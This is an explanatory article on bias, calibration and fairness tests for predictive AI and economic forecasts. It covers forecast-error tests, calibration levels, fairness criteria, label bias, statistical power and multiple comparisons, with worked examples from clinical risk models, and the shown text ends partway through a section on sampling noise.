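# Bias checks before deployment and the later reliability of AI systems

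## What do bias and calibration checks measure?

Bias and calibration checks are statistical tests that compare a system's predictions with the outcomes that followed. Developers and auditors run them before a predictive AI system goes into use, usually on records they already hold. The tests check for predictions that are too high or too low on average, stated probabilities that don't match observed frequencies, and differences between groups of people. Economists have applied similar tests to forecasts of output and inflation since at least the 1960s. People often take a pass as a sign that the system will also be reliable on future cases, and whether they are right depends partly on what the tests measure.

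The hospital risk score eCARTv5 estimates the chance that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours, and it updates the estimate each time new data enter the patient's record. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) fitted the score to 901,491 admissions at seven Illinois hospitals and tested it on almost 1.8 million admissions at 21 hospitals in four other states. They mainly measured the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case that ends in deterioration gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case that does not (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect ranking). The AUROC was 0.834 overall, 0.844 for women, 0.824 for men, and between 0.814 and 0.862 in every racial category. It was 0.828 on 205,946 further admissions that the system scored live. Predicted risks agreed closely with observed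 rates for low scores but were somewhat too low for high ones. Based on these results, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the score for detecting deterioration in ward patients.

### Forecast errors and bias

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. If a central bank forecasts inflation of 2% and prices rise by 3%, the error is +1 percentage point. Bias is a systematic error, where the average error differs from zero, so a positive bias means that forecasts are too low on average. *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (Mincer and Zarnowitz, 1969) defines bias as the mean outcome minus the mean forecast for a whole population of forecasts. A track record is only a sample from that population, so even an unbiased forecaster will have an average error slightly different from zero. A significance test is needed to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would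 produce.

The simplest such test treats each error as a constant plus noise,

error = δ + noise,

and tests the hypothesis that δ is zero. This is the zero-mean-error test. Mincer and Zarnowitz proposed a more demanding one, which now carries their names. It fits a straight line to outcomes and forecasts,

outcome = α + β × forecast + noise,

and tests whether the intercept α is 0 and the slope β is 1 at the same time. If both hold, a forecast of 2% precedes an average outcome of 2%, a forecast of 4% precedes an average outcome of 4%, and so on along the line. A slope below 1 means that outcomes vary less than the forecasts do: high forecasts tend to be too high, and low ones too low. The slope equals 1 only when the errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts themselves, a property that Mincer and Zarnowitz called efficiency and kept apart from unbiasedness. Many later economists call the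 joint test an unbiasedness test all the same.

If the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, the mean error is zero, but the mean error can also be zero with other intercepts and slopes. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, ran both tests on the bank's forecasts going back to 1999. Four quarters ahead, the mean error was 0.13 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.76). The regression gave an intercept of 1.56 and a slope of 0.42, and the test clearly rejected the joint hypothesis of an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, although the sample had only 26 forecasts and the regression has known problems in small samples. On the fitted line, a forecast of 1% corresponds to actual inflation of about 2%, and a forecast of 4% to about 3.2%, so the errors at the two ends have opposite signs and nearly cancel in the mean.

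The result also depends on which cases go into the average. Neither test found significant bias across the Bank's 36 forecasts for one quarter ahead. Seong and Lee then split these forecasts by whether inflation was below or above the Bank's official target at the time. The forecasts had been too high when inflation was below target and too low when it was above. Similarly, an AI system may have no bias overall but still be biased for women, or for patients at one hospital.

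### Calibration

Many AI systems predict the probability of an event. Calibration means that these probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. A single case can't show whether a forecast of 70% was right, because the event either happens or doesn't. Testers have to collect many such forecasts and count how often the event happened.

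In practice testers check this at several levels of strictness. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, distinguish four:

- Mean calibration requires the average predicted probability to equal the overall frequency of the event. It is the counterpart of a zero mean error.
- Weak calibration requires, in addition, that the probabilities are on average neither too extreme nor too timid. Its measure is the calibration slope, which comes from a regression of the outcome on the prediction, expressed in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)). As in the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, the ideal slope is 1, and a lower one means predictions that are too extreme.
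- Moderate calibration requires the match at every level of predicted probability: 10% of the cases given 10%, 40% of the cases given 40%. This is what people normally mean by the word.
- Strong calibration requires the match for every combination of the characteristics that the model uses, say for 60-year-old smokers with a particular blood result. Van Calster and colleagues regard it as unachievable in practice.

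One worked example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It was tested on 894 women whose data were not used to develop it. The predicted probabilities added up to about 353 malignant tumours, but 434 tumours were malignant, a ratio of observed to expected events of 1.23. The calibration slope was 0.93, close to the ideal of 1, so the spread of the probabilities was about right, but their level was too low almost everywhere. The AUROC was still 0.91 because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but would make even the women at highest risk appear safe.

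For eCARTv5, Churpek and colleagues reported a calibration intercept of 0.36 and a slope of 1.07 on the live admissions. If both describe a single fitted line, a predicted risk of 2% corresponds to an observed rate of about 2.2%, and a predicted risk of 30% to about 37%.

The economists' tests and the calibration checks are related. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, treat both numerical forecasts and probabilities as calibrated when a user can take them at face value, so that the outcome averages x when the forecast is x. For forecasts scored by squared error, they split miscalibration into two nonnegative parts. The first is the squared bias, which a forecaster could remove by adding the same number to every forecast, and the second is the miscalibration that remains after that shift. The zero-mean-error test can detect only the squared bias.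 The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression also detects the linear part of the remainder, and a plot of observed frequencies against predicted ones can show curved departures as well.

### Three criteria for comparing groups

Hospitals, lenders and courts often use a threshold to turn a probability into a decision. With a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 of the 894 women as high risk. Of these, 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 a benign one. It missed another 20 women who had a malignant tumour. Its true positive rate, the share of malignant cases it flagged, was 414 out of 434, or 95%. Its false positive rate, the share of benign cases it flagged, was 164 out of 460, or 36%. Of the women it flagged, 72% had a malignant tumour.

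A fairness gap is the difference between two groups in a measure of this kind. Three criteria for having no gap are common, and Asiaee and Aryan (2026) formally define all three in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. Demographic parity holds when the system flags the same share of each group. Equalized odds holds when the groups have the same true positive and false positive rates. Predictive parity holds when flags are correct equally often in each group. The invented counts below describe a system that screens 100 people from each of two groups.

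| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Has the condition, flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Has the condition, not flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Does not have it, flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Does not have it, not flagged | 40 | 64 |
| Share flagged (demographic parity) | 50% | 32% |
| True positive rate (equalized odds) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (equalized odds) | 20% | 20% |
| Share of flags that are right (predictive parity) | 80% | 50% |

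This system satisfies equalized odds but fails the other two criteria because the condition is more common in group A. An auditor who compared only error rates would pass it, but one who compared how often flagged people in each group have the condition would not.

Real audits also find that a model can perform equally across groups on some measures and unequally on another. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) built research models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery on US veterans, patterned on a risk calculator that surgeons already use. In the first round of tests, the researchers found no difference between Black and White patients, or between women and men, in AUROC or in the ratio of observed to expected events. Yet at a common threshold, the pneumonia model detected a smaller share of women's cases than of men's, with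 a gap of 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 34).

### The data behind a check

A test result also depends on which of four kinds of data was used. Fitting data are the cases that the model learned from. Held-out data are cases from the same source, usually from the same period, that developers kept back from fitting. Data from another place come from a hospital, region or institution that contributed nothing to the model, and later data come from after the period of fitting. Davis and colleagues used every kind except data from another place. They fitted and tuned their models on 80% of the surgical cases from 2013, held out the other 20% for the first tests, and then followed the models from 2014 to 2023. The 21 hospitals that tested eCARTv5 supplied data from another place, and the live admissions of 2023 and 2024 were also later data.

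Many studies do not test this thoroughly. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review, sorted 169 studies of AI for kidney disease by the data they used for testing. In 136 of them, the reviewers found no clear held-out or external test. Twelve used held-out data from the same patient cohort, 17 tested at another place or institution, and four used some other independent dataset. None had a separate test on data from a later period.

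The names for these tests vary between fields and even within medicine. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) counts a test on later patients at the same hospital as external validation, whereas *From assistant to collaborator*, a review of AI in kidney failure care, counts a split by date within one institution's data as internal validation.

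"In-sample" is more confusing, because economists and machine-learning researchers mean different things by it. In machine learning it normally refers to the data that a model learned from. *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time* (Croushore, 2025), which studies a US survey of professional forecasters, uses the term as economists do, for the years over which a researcher estimates the bias. If a researcher computes the average error over the surveys of 1971 to 1975 and adds it to the forecast for early 1976, the years up to 1975 are in-sample and 1976 is out-of-sample. A machine-learning researcher would call all the forecasts out-of-sample, because the forecasters made them before the outcomes were known.

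From here on, an in-sample check means a check on data used to fit, choose or approve a system. An out-of-sample test uses outcomes that played no part in fitting or choosing the system and, in forecasting, that came later than the data used. How the data were used therefore matters as much as where they came from. Held-out cases are out-of-sample for a model fitted only to other cases, but if developers compare five models on them and keep the best, they become in-sample for the chosen model. By this standard, even the live admissions behind eCARTv5 are in-sample for the product that the FDA cleared, and the patients who came afterwards are out-of-sample.

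### From a pass to a prediction

People who commission these checks want to know about future cases. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) spent 115 person-hours auditing two models that estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year. One was already flagging Stanford inpatients to clinicians for a possible conversation about their wishes for care. Waiting for actual deaths would have taken too long, so the auditors asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within one or two years, and compared the models with their answers. They then presented the results to ten clinicians, who all said that overall performance and performance in subgroups would affect their decision to use a model. Nine said the same of calibration.

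Ten is a small number, but the answer is natural because a doctor deciding whether to use a model is thinking about the next patient. Drawing a conclusion about that patient from the audit takes three steps, which the veterans' readmission model can illustrate.

1. *The test found no bias, so there was none.* Here a sample stands in for the population behind it. In the held-out cases from 2013, the ratio of observed to expected readmissions differed between Black and White patients by only 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.078 below zero to 0.079 above it. The reader concludes that the model had no such gap in 2013.
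2. *There was none, so there will be none.* The reader now expects no gap in 2014 or in 2023 either. Mincer and Zarnowitz spelled out the assumption behind a similar move, the correction of new forecasts by the average error of old ones: the process that generates the outcomes stays basically unchanged, and so does the method of forecasting.
3. *There will be none, so errors will be small.* A statement about averages becomes a statement about individual predictions. A surgeon who sees a readmission risk of 12% on the screen takes it to be close to the truth for the patient in the room.

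## Can a system pass these checks and still make large errors?

A system can pass a bias test and still be far off on every case, because bias is only one part of error. Suppose a model predicts how many beds a hospital will need each day, and its errors alternate between +20 and −20. The average error is zero, so the model passes the zero-mean-error test even though every prediction is off by 20 beds.

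The general relation takes one line of algebra. Write b for the average error and split each error e into b and a deviation, e − b. Squaring gives

e² = b² + 2b(e − b) + (e − b)².

When we average over all cases, the middle term disappears, because deviations from an average sum to zero. What remains is

mean squared error = bias² + variance of the errors.

The bed model has a mean squared error of 0 + 400. A second model that is exactly five beds too low every day has a mean squared error of 25 + 0. The test passes the first model and rejects the second, although the second is much more accurate and its error is easy to correct. The third step of the inference, from no bias to small errors, therefore fails even when the first two steps hold.

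### Calibrated forecasts with little information

Calibration is a stricter requirement than zero average error, but a system that meets it can still make large errors. The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated. The squared error is 0.7² = 0.49 on wet days and 0.3² = 0.09 on dry days, so the forecaster's score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. A perfect forecaster is also calibrated but scores 0.

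If we group the days by the forecast given, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + outcome variance.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days it was given. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) uses this quantity as its calibration score. Resolution is the average squared distance between those frequencies and the overall frequency of rain, so it is high when the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. Outcome variance depends only on the climate and here equals 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The forecaster who always says 30% has no miscalibration and no resolution. The perfect forecaster also has no miscalibration but has a resolution of 0.21, which brings the score down to zero.

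*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) has an example that shows how much the two parts can differ. The weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8, and three forecasters predict the same ten days, five of which are wet. Jain and Perchet report which of them pass a calibration test with a fixed margin of error, and the scores can be calculated from their data.

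| Forecasts | Calibration test | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20% (the true chances) | Pass | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 60% or 40% | Pass | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 100% or 0% | Fail | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The extreme forecasts are more accurate than the vague ones, yet they fail where the vague ones pass. They are also easier to fix, because reading 100% as 80% and 0% as 20% gives the best forecasts in the table, whereas relabelling the vague forecasts cannot add the information they lack.

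Some forecasters may prefer to be vague, and a calibration test will not detect this. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform as an example. The platform gains a reputation from precise forecasts, but users leave sooner when they get a clear answer, so its best strategy can be to make its forecasts less precise than it could.

### Biases that cancel between groups

Suppose a model gives every patient a 30% risk, but the true rate is 20% among younger patients and 40% among older ones. If the two groups are the same size, the overall rate is 30%, so the model is calibrated, even though its estimate is ten points too high for younger patients and ten points too low for older ones. An auditor who splits the patients by age will see these errors, but one who splits them by sex may miss them.

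Multicalibration is meant to solve this problem by requiring calibration within every group in a large collection. The groups may overlap, such as women, people over 60, and women over 60. This requirement lies between moderate and strong calibration. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that for any collection of large groups, some predictor meets the requirement to within a chosen tolerance and is only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. One way to build such a predictor is to find a group and a level of prediction where the average outcome differs from the prediction, shift those predictions, and repeat until no such differences remain.

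Companies were slow to adopt this. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, say this was because companies had to specify the groups by hand, the earlier methods scaled poorly, and those methods could worsen other measures of performance. Their method doesn't need hand-picked groups, and Meta now uses it in hundreds of production models.

Some measures of multicalibration weight each group's error by the group's size. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) warns that a small group can then add little to the total even when its calibration is poor. For example, if a group makes up 1% of cases and its predictions are off by 20 percentage points, it adds only 0.2 points. The paper therefore also reports the worst group's error without weighting it by size.

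The checks also miss any pattern that the chosen groups don't pick out. In an example from Foster and Vohra's survey, the weather endlessly repeats a cycle of two wet days and two dry days. A constant 50% forecast is calibrated over all days, over odd-numbered days and over even-numbered days. But the weather on the last two days is enough to predict the next day's without error.

### Passing without knowing anything

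A system can pass the zero-mean-error test with no knowledge of the subject. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a method for forecasting rain that does this. The forecaster says 100% if past forecasts have been too low on average, 0% if they have been too high, and 50% if they are exactly balanced. The running total of errors then never moves more than 50 percentage points from zero, so after 100 days the average error is at most half a percentage point. But if wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one, every forecast from the second day on is completely wrong.

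Full calibration is harder to fake. An opponent who can work out each forecast in advance could make it sunny whenever the forecast chance of rain is 50% or more and rainy whenever it is less, which would leave the forecaster badly calibrated. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treated the problem as a game against such an opponent, whom they called Nature. They showed that Nature wins if the forecaster can't randomize, but that some randomized method brings forecasts and frequencies as close together as desired in the long run, on any sequence of outcomes.

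Their later survey proves this as follows. Let the forecaster use only the probabilities 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. If the forecaster knew the odds by which its opponent, Nature, chooses the weather, it could calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest of these values. Over enough days, the expected calibration score would be no more than about 1/k. By the minimax theorem of game theory, in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who may randomize can secure the same result without knowing the opponent's strategy. So some randomized method achieves this score against every sequence with no knowledge of the weather.

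Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a very wide class of tests cannot reliably expose a forecaster who doesn't know the true probabilities. If a test ends after a finite number of periods, and a forecaster who reports the true probabilities would very probably pass it whatever those probabilities are, then an ignorant forecaster can pass it with the same probability. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no time limit, provided that the tester uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts actually made. The ignorant forecaster's chance of passing is then lower, but the difference can be made arbitrarily small.

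*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) describes a test that doesn't involve calibration. A forecaster announces a probability for every possible ten-day sequence of rain and sun, and passes if the sequence that occurs has a higher probability in the forecast than in the tester's benchmark. The forecaster can exploit this test by picking one sequence at random, giving it a probability of zero, and spreading its benchmark probability over all the others. Every other sequence then has a higher probability than in the benchmark. Since there are 1,024 possible sequences, the chance of failing is at most 1 in 1,024.

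These theorems rest on the strong assumptions that the forecaster knows the test and can randomize, and that the tester won't rule out any process in advance. Pomatto shows that some restrictions on the possible processes allow a tester to tell informed forecasters from ignorant ones. Other restrictions are not enough for a finite test. In *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) consider processes in which the order of the outcomes carries no information. They find that an ignorant forecaster can still pass any finite test that reliably passes an informed one, although an infinite test can screen out the ignorant forecaster. The forecaster's computing power also matters. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, Fortnow and Vohra designed a fast test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring numbers, which is thought unlikely to have an efficient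 method.

A frozen model that developers score once on held-out cases before release can't adjust its later answers to its earlier errors, so it can't use the recipe for rain. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that such models pass by trickery. They matter more for systems that developers keep recalibrating on recent outcomes, since a good calibration record may then reflect the adjustments more than any knowledge of the cases. Foster and Vohra also point out that calibration is agreement between forecasts and past outcomes. Agreement with future outcomes is a stronger property, which they call merging.

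Comparing forecasters with each other avoids part of the problem. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) show in *Comparative Testing of Experts* that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, to any desired precision and within a fixed time, even if the tester has no prior knowledge of the process. The test compares how likely the actual outcomes were under each forecaster's probabilities. In Jain and Perchet's ten-day example, the sequence of rain and sun was 5.6 times as likely under the true chances as under the vague forecasts, though both sets of forecasts were calibrated.

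The condition that one forecaster knows the truth is hard to meet. Foster and Vohra report that when none of them knows it, each can independently produce false forecasts that pass a test meant to find the one who does. A comparison also needs outcomes that are relevant to both sides. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a decision-maker and a rival adviser when everyone sees only the result of the option the decision-maker chose. If the two choose at the same time, a scoring rule can identify the better informed in the long run. If one reacts to the other's choice, no scoring rule can do so in general. Even when they choose at the same time, a decision-maker who wants to win the comparison may not pick the best option. With two options, no scoring rule can both identify the better informed and secure more than half the benefit of the best decisions.

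### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

These checks assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, but records can be wrong. Statistical offices, for example, revise their figures for output and inflation. The problem can be worse in fairness audits, because the recorded outcome is often another person's decision. If past employers favoured younger applicants, a model that copies their decisions will look accurate, and its errors may look evenly spread across age groups.

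In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues could estimate how much this matters because they had data from an experiment. Researchers had sent about 40,000 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The résumés listed comparable skills and experience for applicants of different ages, so the callback rates should have been equal. Employers called back 19% of the young applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones.

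They measured fairness as the false positive rate of younger applicants minus that of older ones, where a false positive is an applicant whom the model selects but whose label says they should not get a callback. A hypothetical example shows how sensitive this measure is to errors in the labels. Suppose each group has 100 applicants labeled "no callback", and the model selects 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones, a gap of 10 points. Suppose also that 20 other younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and the model selected 15 of them. With correct labels, the younger group has 45 false positives out of 120, or 37.5%. If 20 of the older applicants labeled "no callback" missed out only because of their age, and the model selected 15 of them, the older group has 5 false positives out of 80, or about 6%. Correcting the labels widens the gap to about 31 points without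 any change to the model.

The problem was less severe in the real data, but it was still there. Sariola and colleagues used a common remedy, removing older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both groups had the same callback rate. On the original test labels, the resulting random forest had a gap of −0.031, which suggests a slight preference for older applicants. They then estimated how much age had affected each callback, and changed the test labels with the largest estimated effects until the callback rates in the test data were equal too. On the changed labels, the random forest had a gap of +0.042, a preference for younger applicants, and a neural network had a gap of +0.095.

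The change of sign is more convincing than the exact figures, because the figures depend on which labels the procedure changes, and even an experiment with comparable résumés can't show who deserved a callback. The study also covers only one dataset and one kind of discrimination. Still, an auditor with ordinary hiring records would have had only the reassuring number.

More data of the same kind would not have helped. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, stress that when the measurement is biased, accurate prediction of the recorded outcome produces systematic errors about the real one, and that these errors can't be detected from the records without knowing how the bias arose. Even a model with correct labels may treat nearly identical applicants differently. *Mitigating Label Bias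 with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) splits the bias of a model that perfectly predicts a biased label into a part due to the label and a part that would remain if the label were unbiased, and the second part need not be zero.

Pfohl and colleagues' main argument concerns data that are correct and representative. Auditors often compare a measure such as accuracy across groups and treat equal results as a sign of fairness. Suppose a disease affects 10% of one group and 40% of another, and group membership is the only useful predictor. The most accurate yes-or-no prediction is "no" for everyone, which is right for 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. An auditor would find a gap of 30 percentage points, even though no model could be more accurate for either group. Closing the gap would require making the predictions for the first group worse.

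The researchers examined six ways groups can differ, such as in their characteristics, in how common the outcome is, or in how the outcome depends on the characteristics. The best possible prediction did not guarantee equal performance in any of them. They suggest comparing each group with the whole population after reweighting the population to match the group, for example in its mix of characteristics. However, a badly fitted model can pass some of these comparisons, just as the best model does.

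### What a pass rules out

If the labels are right and the test is sensitive enough, a pass rules out some failures on the data tested. A zero average error means that shifting every forecast by the same amount would not improve the forecasts. The individual errors can still be large. For example, the recipe for rain has a Brier score close to 1, the worst possible, on alternating days.

The stricter checks do impose a ceiling. If a forecaster is calibrated, miscalibration is zero and the Brier score can't exceed the outcome variance, which was 0.21 where it rained on 30% of days. For numerical forecasts that meet the Mincer-Zarnowitz conditions, the errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts, so that

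variance of outcomes = variance of forecasts + variance of errors.

The errors can't vary more than the outcomes do. In both cases, the forecasts' squared error is no larger than it would be if the system always predicted the average outcome. That is a low standard for an expensive system, but some systems would fail it.

Calibration also rules out exaggeration in the long run. Jain and Perchet show that calibrated forecasts can then be the true probabilities or averages of them, but nothing more extreme. Someone who always takes the best action for a calibrated forecast also does at least as well in the long run as they would by repeating any single action. For example, a person who follows calibrated rain forecasts will do at least as well as if they had always or never carried an umbrella, though they might have done better with a better forecaster.

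### When bias is worth accepting

Mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so adding a little bias can reduce the error if it removes enough variance. For example, a small hospital might have a true readmission rate of 14%, against a national average of 12%. Its own records give an unbiased estimate, but with so few patients the standard error is 3 points, so the mean squared error is 3² = 9. The midpoint between that estimate and the national average is one point too low on average, but its standard error is only 1.5 points. Its mean squared error is therefore 1² + 1.5² = 3.25, little more than a third of the original. Many statistical and machine-learning methods deliberately pull estimates towards an average in this way.

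Another reason is that forecasting too low and forecasting too high can do unequal harm. Suppose a missing hospital bed does four times as much harm as an empty one. Adding a bed to the plan is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above one in five, so the hospital should plan for a number that demand exceeds on only 20% of days. If demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, that number is about 108. A planning forecast of 108 is the right number to prepare for, but it is eight beds too high on average and would fail any unbiasedness test with enough data.

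Models that give probabilities have less need for such a bias, because the threshold for action can reflect the harm from each kind of error. A threshold of 10% for flagging an ovarian tumour implies that missing a malignant one is as bad as nine needless flags. Net benefit is a measure that includes this kind of trade-off, and Pfohl and colleagues found it useful in their simulations. When they gave models information about group membership, the true positive rate often rose while the true negative rate fell, or the reverse, but net benefit improved. The ADNEX tumour model also does better on this measure. Its probabilities were clearly too low, yet at the 10% threshold its 414 correct flags and 164 needless ones are worth 414 − 164/9, or about 396 correct flags. Flagging all 894 women would be worth 434 − 460/9, or about 383, so a hospital that rejected ADNEX for its bias and flagged everyone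 instead would have been worse off.

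## How much bias can a test fail to detect?

A test can miss a large bias when it covers few people from one of the groups, so it is risky to conclude that a model has no bias because a test found none, even when the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose a model gets 10% of cases wrong in one group and 15% in another, and an auditor checks 1,000 people from the first group and 50 from the second. At the usual 5% significance level, the auditor will miss this gap and pass the model about 84% of the time.

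### Power and the smaller group

The 16% is the power of the test, the probability that it detects a bias of a given size when the bias exists. Power depends on how large the bias is relative to the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, set out the calculation for comparisons between groups. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the samples contain n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error of the difference is

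√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

In the example, the standard error is √(0.00009 + 0.00255), or 5.1 percentage points, slightly more than the gap itself. The test rejects "no difference" only when the estimated gap is at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 10 points. The estimates scatter around 5 points, so most fall below that threshold.

Almost all the uncertainty comes from having only 50 people in the second group, so adding a million people to the first group would raise the power only from 16% to 17%. To reach 80%, a common target, the auditor needs about 560 people in the second group. With 50, the power reaches 80% only if the gap is about 18 points, such as an error rate of 28% against 10%.

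An auditor who can choose how many people to sample from each group can use a slightly smaller sample. Singh and colleagues show that the best split is in proportion to each group's standard deviation, here √(p(1 − p)). The auditor then needs about 620 people from the first group and 740 from the second, or 1,360 in total instead of 1,560.

Many fairness measures require a larger sample than these figures suggest, because they are calculated from only some of the people in each group. A true positive rate, for example, is calculated only from people who have the condition. If 10% of a group has it, an auditor who needs 560 such cases has to find 5,600 people.

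Some groups are too small for a test to detect any gap. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate where this "no-power" zone begins. If a system rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, for the test to find a significantly higher rejection rate. By a rough calculation, the chance that 35 randomly chosen applicants are all rejected is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, the most that a two-sided 5% test allows in one direction. For 20 applicants the chance is 12%, so a system could reject every member of a group of 20 and still pass.

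Power also depends on the choice of test. *FairTree* (2026) compares two tests for differences in a model's average loss between groups. Both gave false alarms about 5% of the time, but one of them, a permutation test, had almost no power to detect moderate gaps, while the other detected a meaningful share of them.

Some auditing methods still treat a non-significant result as proof of fairness. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose a method that issues a "certificate of fairness" whenever the confidence region for the gaps includes zero. Such a rule would certify the model in the example 84% of the time, despite its five-point gap. It would certify the model even more often if the auditor had fewer than 50 people from the second group, so a developer could make a certificate more likely by collecting less data on minorities.

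### The first tests of the veterans' models

The surgery models of Davis and colleagues show how much bias a real test can miss. Women accounted for 13,118 (7.6%) of the cases from 2013. The first tests used a held-out fifth of all cases, which should have included about 2,600 women. About 1.1% of all patients died within 30 days, and the rate was lower for women, so probably fewer than 30 of these women died.

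The mortality model's AUROC measures how well it ranks patients by risk. The estimate for women was 0.023 higher than for men, but there were so few deaths that the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.218 lower to 0.122 higher. Since more than nine in ten patients were men, the men's AUROC must have been close to the overall 0.877. The women's could then be anywhere between about 0.66 (mediocre) and 1.00 (perfect). The paper accurately states that the researchers "did not observe differences" in AUROC, but the test could not rule out large ones.

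The ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.34 lower for women than for men, with an interval from 0.67 lower to 0.09 higher. The overall ratio was 0.92, so the ratio for women was roughly 0.6. If that estimate is right, the model predicted about five deaths among women for every three that occurred. This too counted as no observed difference because the interval included zero.

The comparison of readmissions between Black and White patients was much more informative. The interval for the difference in the same ratio stayed within 0.08 of zero, which excludes any large gap. Readmissions were more than eight times as common as deaths, and there were more than twice as many Black patients as women. The paper reports both results in the same sentence, and only the intervals show how much they differ in precision. Davis and colleagues do warn that the estimates for women were imprecise, and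 they were mainly interested in how the gaps changed after 2013.

### Gaps that arise by chance

The opposite error is to find a bias that doesn't exist. When there is no bias, a test at the 5% significance level still finds one 5% of the time, so an auditor who runs many tests should expect some false alarms. With 20 independent groups and no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

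In their first tests, Davis and colleagues made 54 comparisons, using nine measures for each of three outcomes and two pairs of groups, without correcting for the number of comparisons. If there were no real gaps, two or three of the 54 intervals would be expected to exclude zero. Sixteen clearly did, so most of those gaps are probably not due to chance. The 18-point gap between women and men in the detection of pneumonia is less certain, because its interval started at only 1 point. If the estimate is roughly normal, its p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large when no real one exists, is about 0.03.

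The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 groups, each test uses a level of 0.25% instead of 5%. But this makes real gaps harder to find. In the example with 1,000 and 560 people, the power drops from 80% to about 41%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a limit, which is 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests. The auditor then flags the largest p-value that is no higher than its limit, along with all the smaller ones. The pneumonia gap would fail under both methods.

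Some tests also give false alarms more often than their stated rate. Economists often check forecasts by regressing the errors on something the forecaster already knew, such as last quarter's inflation. If the forecasts make full use of that information, the slope should be zero. Mankiw and Shapiro (1985), in *Do We Reject Too Often?*, showed by simulation that in small samples the usual test rejects a zero slope too often when the series is highly autoregressive (each value stays close to the one before). This happens largely because a surprise rise in inflation is a forecast error this quarter and also raises the known value that enters the regression next quarter.

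Campbell and Dufour (1991), in *Over-rejections in rational expectations models*, used simulated samples of 100 observations to measure how often a test rejects a true hypothesis. Without feedback, a nominal 5% test did so 5.2% of the time. With strong feedback the rate was 8.1%, and it rose to 18.4% when the series was also more persistent. The Bank of Korea regression described earlier used only 26 forecasts, so its clear rejection may be partly due to the test's tendency to over-reject.

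Campbell and Dufour's remedy uses only the signs of the errors. For each period, they check whether the error is positive or negative and whether the known variable is above or below its average so far. If the errors are equally likely to be positive or negative whatever happened before, the two signs agree half the time, like a fair coin toss. The test's false alarm rate is then known exactly, even in small samples.

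### Noise that looks like unfairness

When there are many groups, auditors often summarize the differences in one number, such as the gap between the best and the worst group. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common measures of this kind are too high on average because they count sampling noise as disparity. For the variance of performance across groups, the excess has a simple form:

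expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

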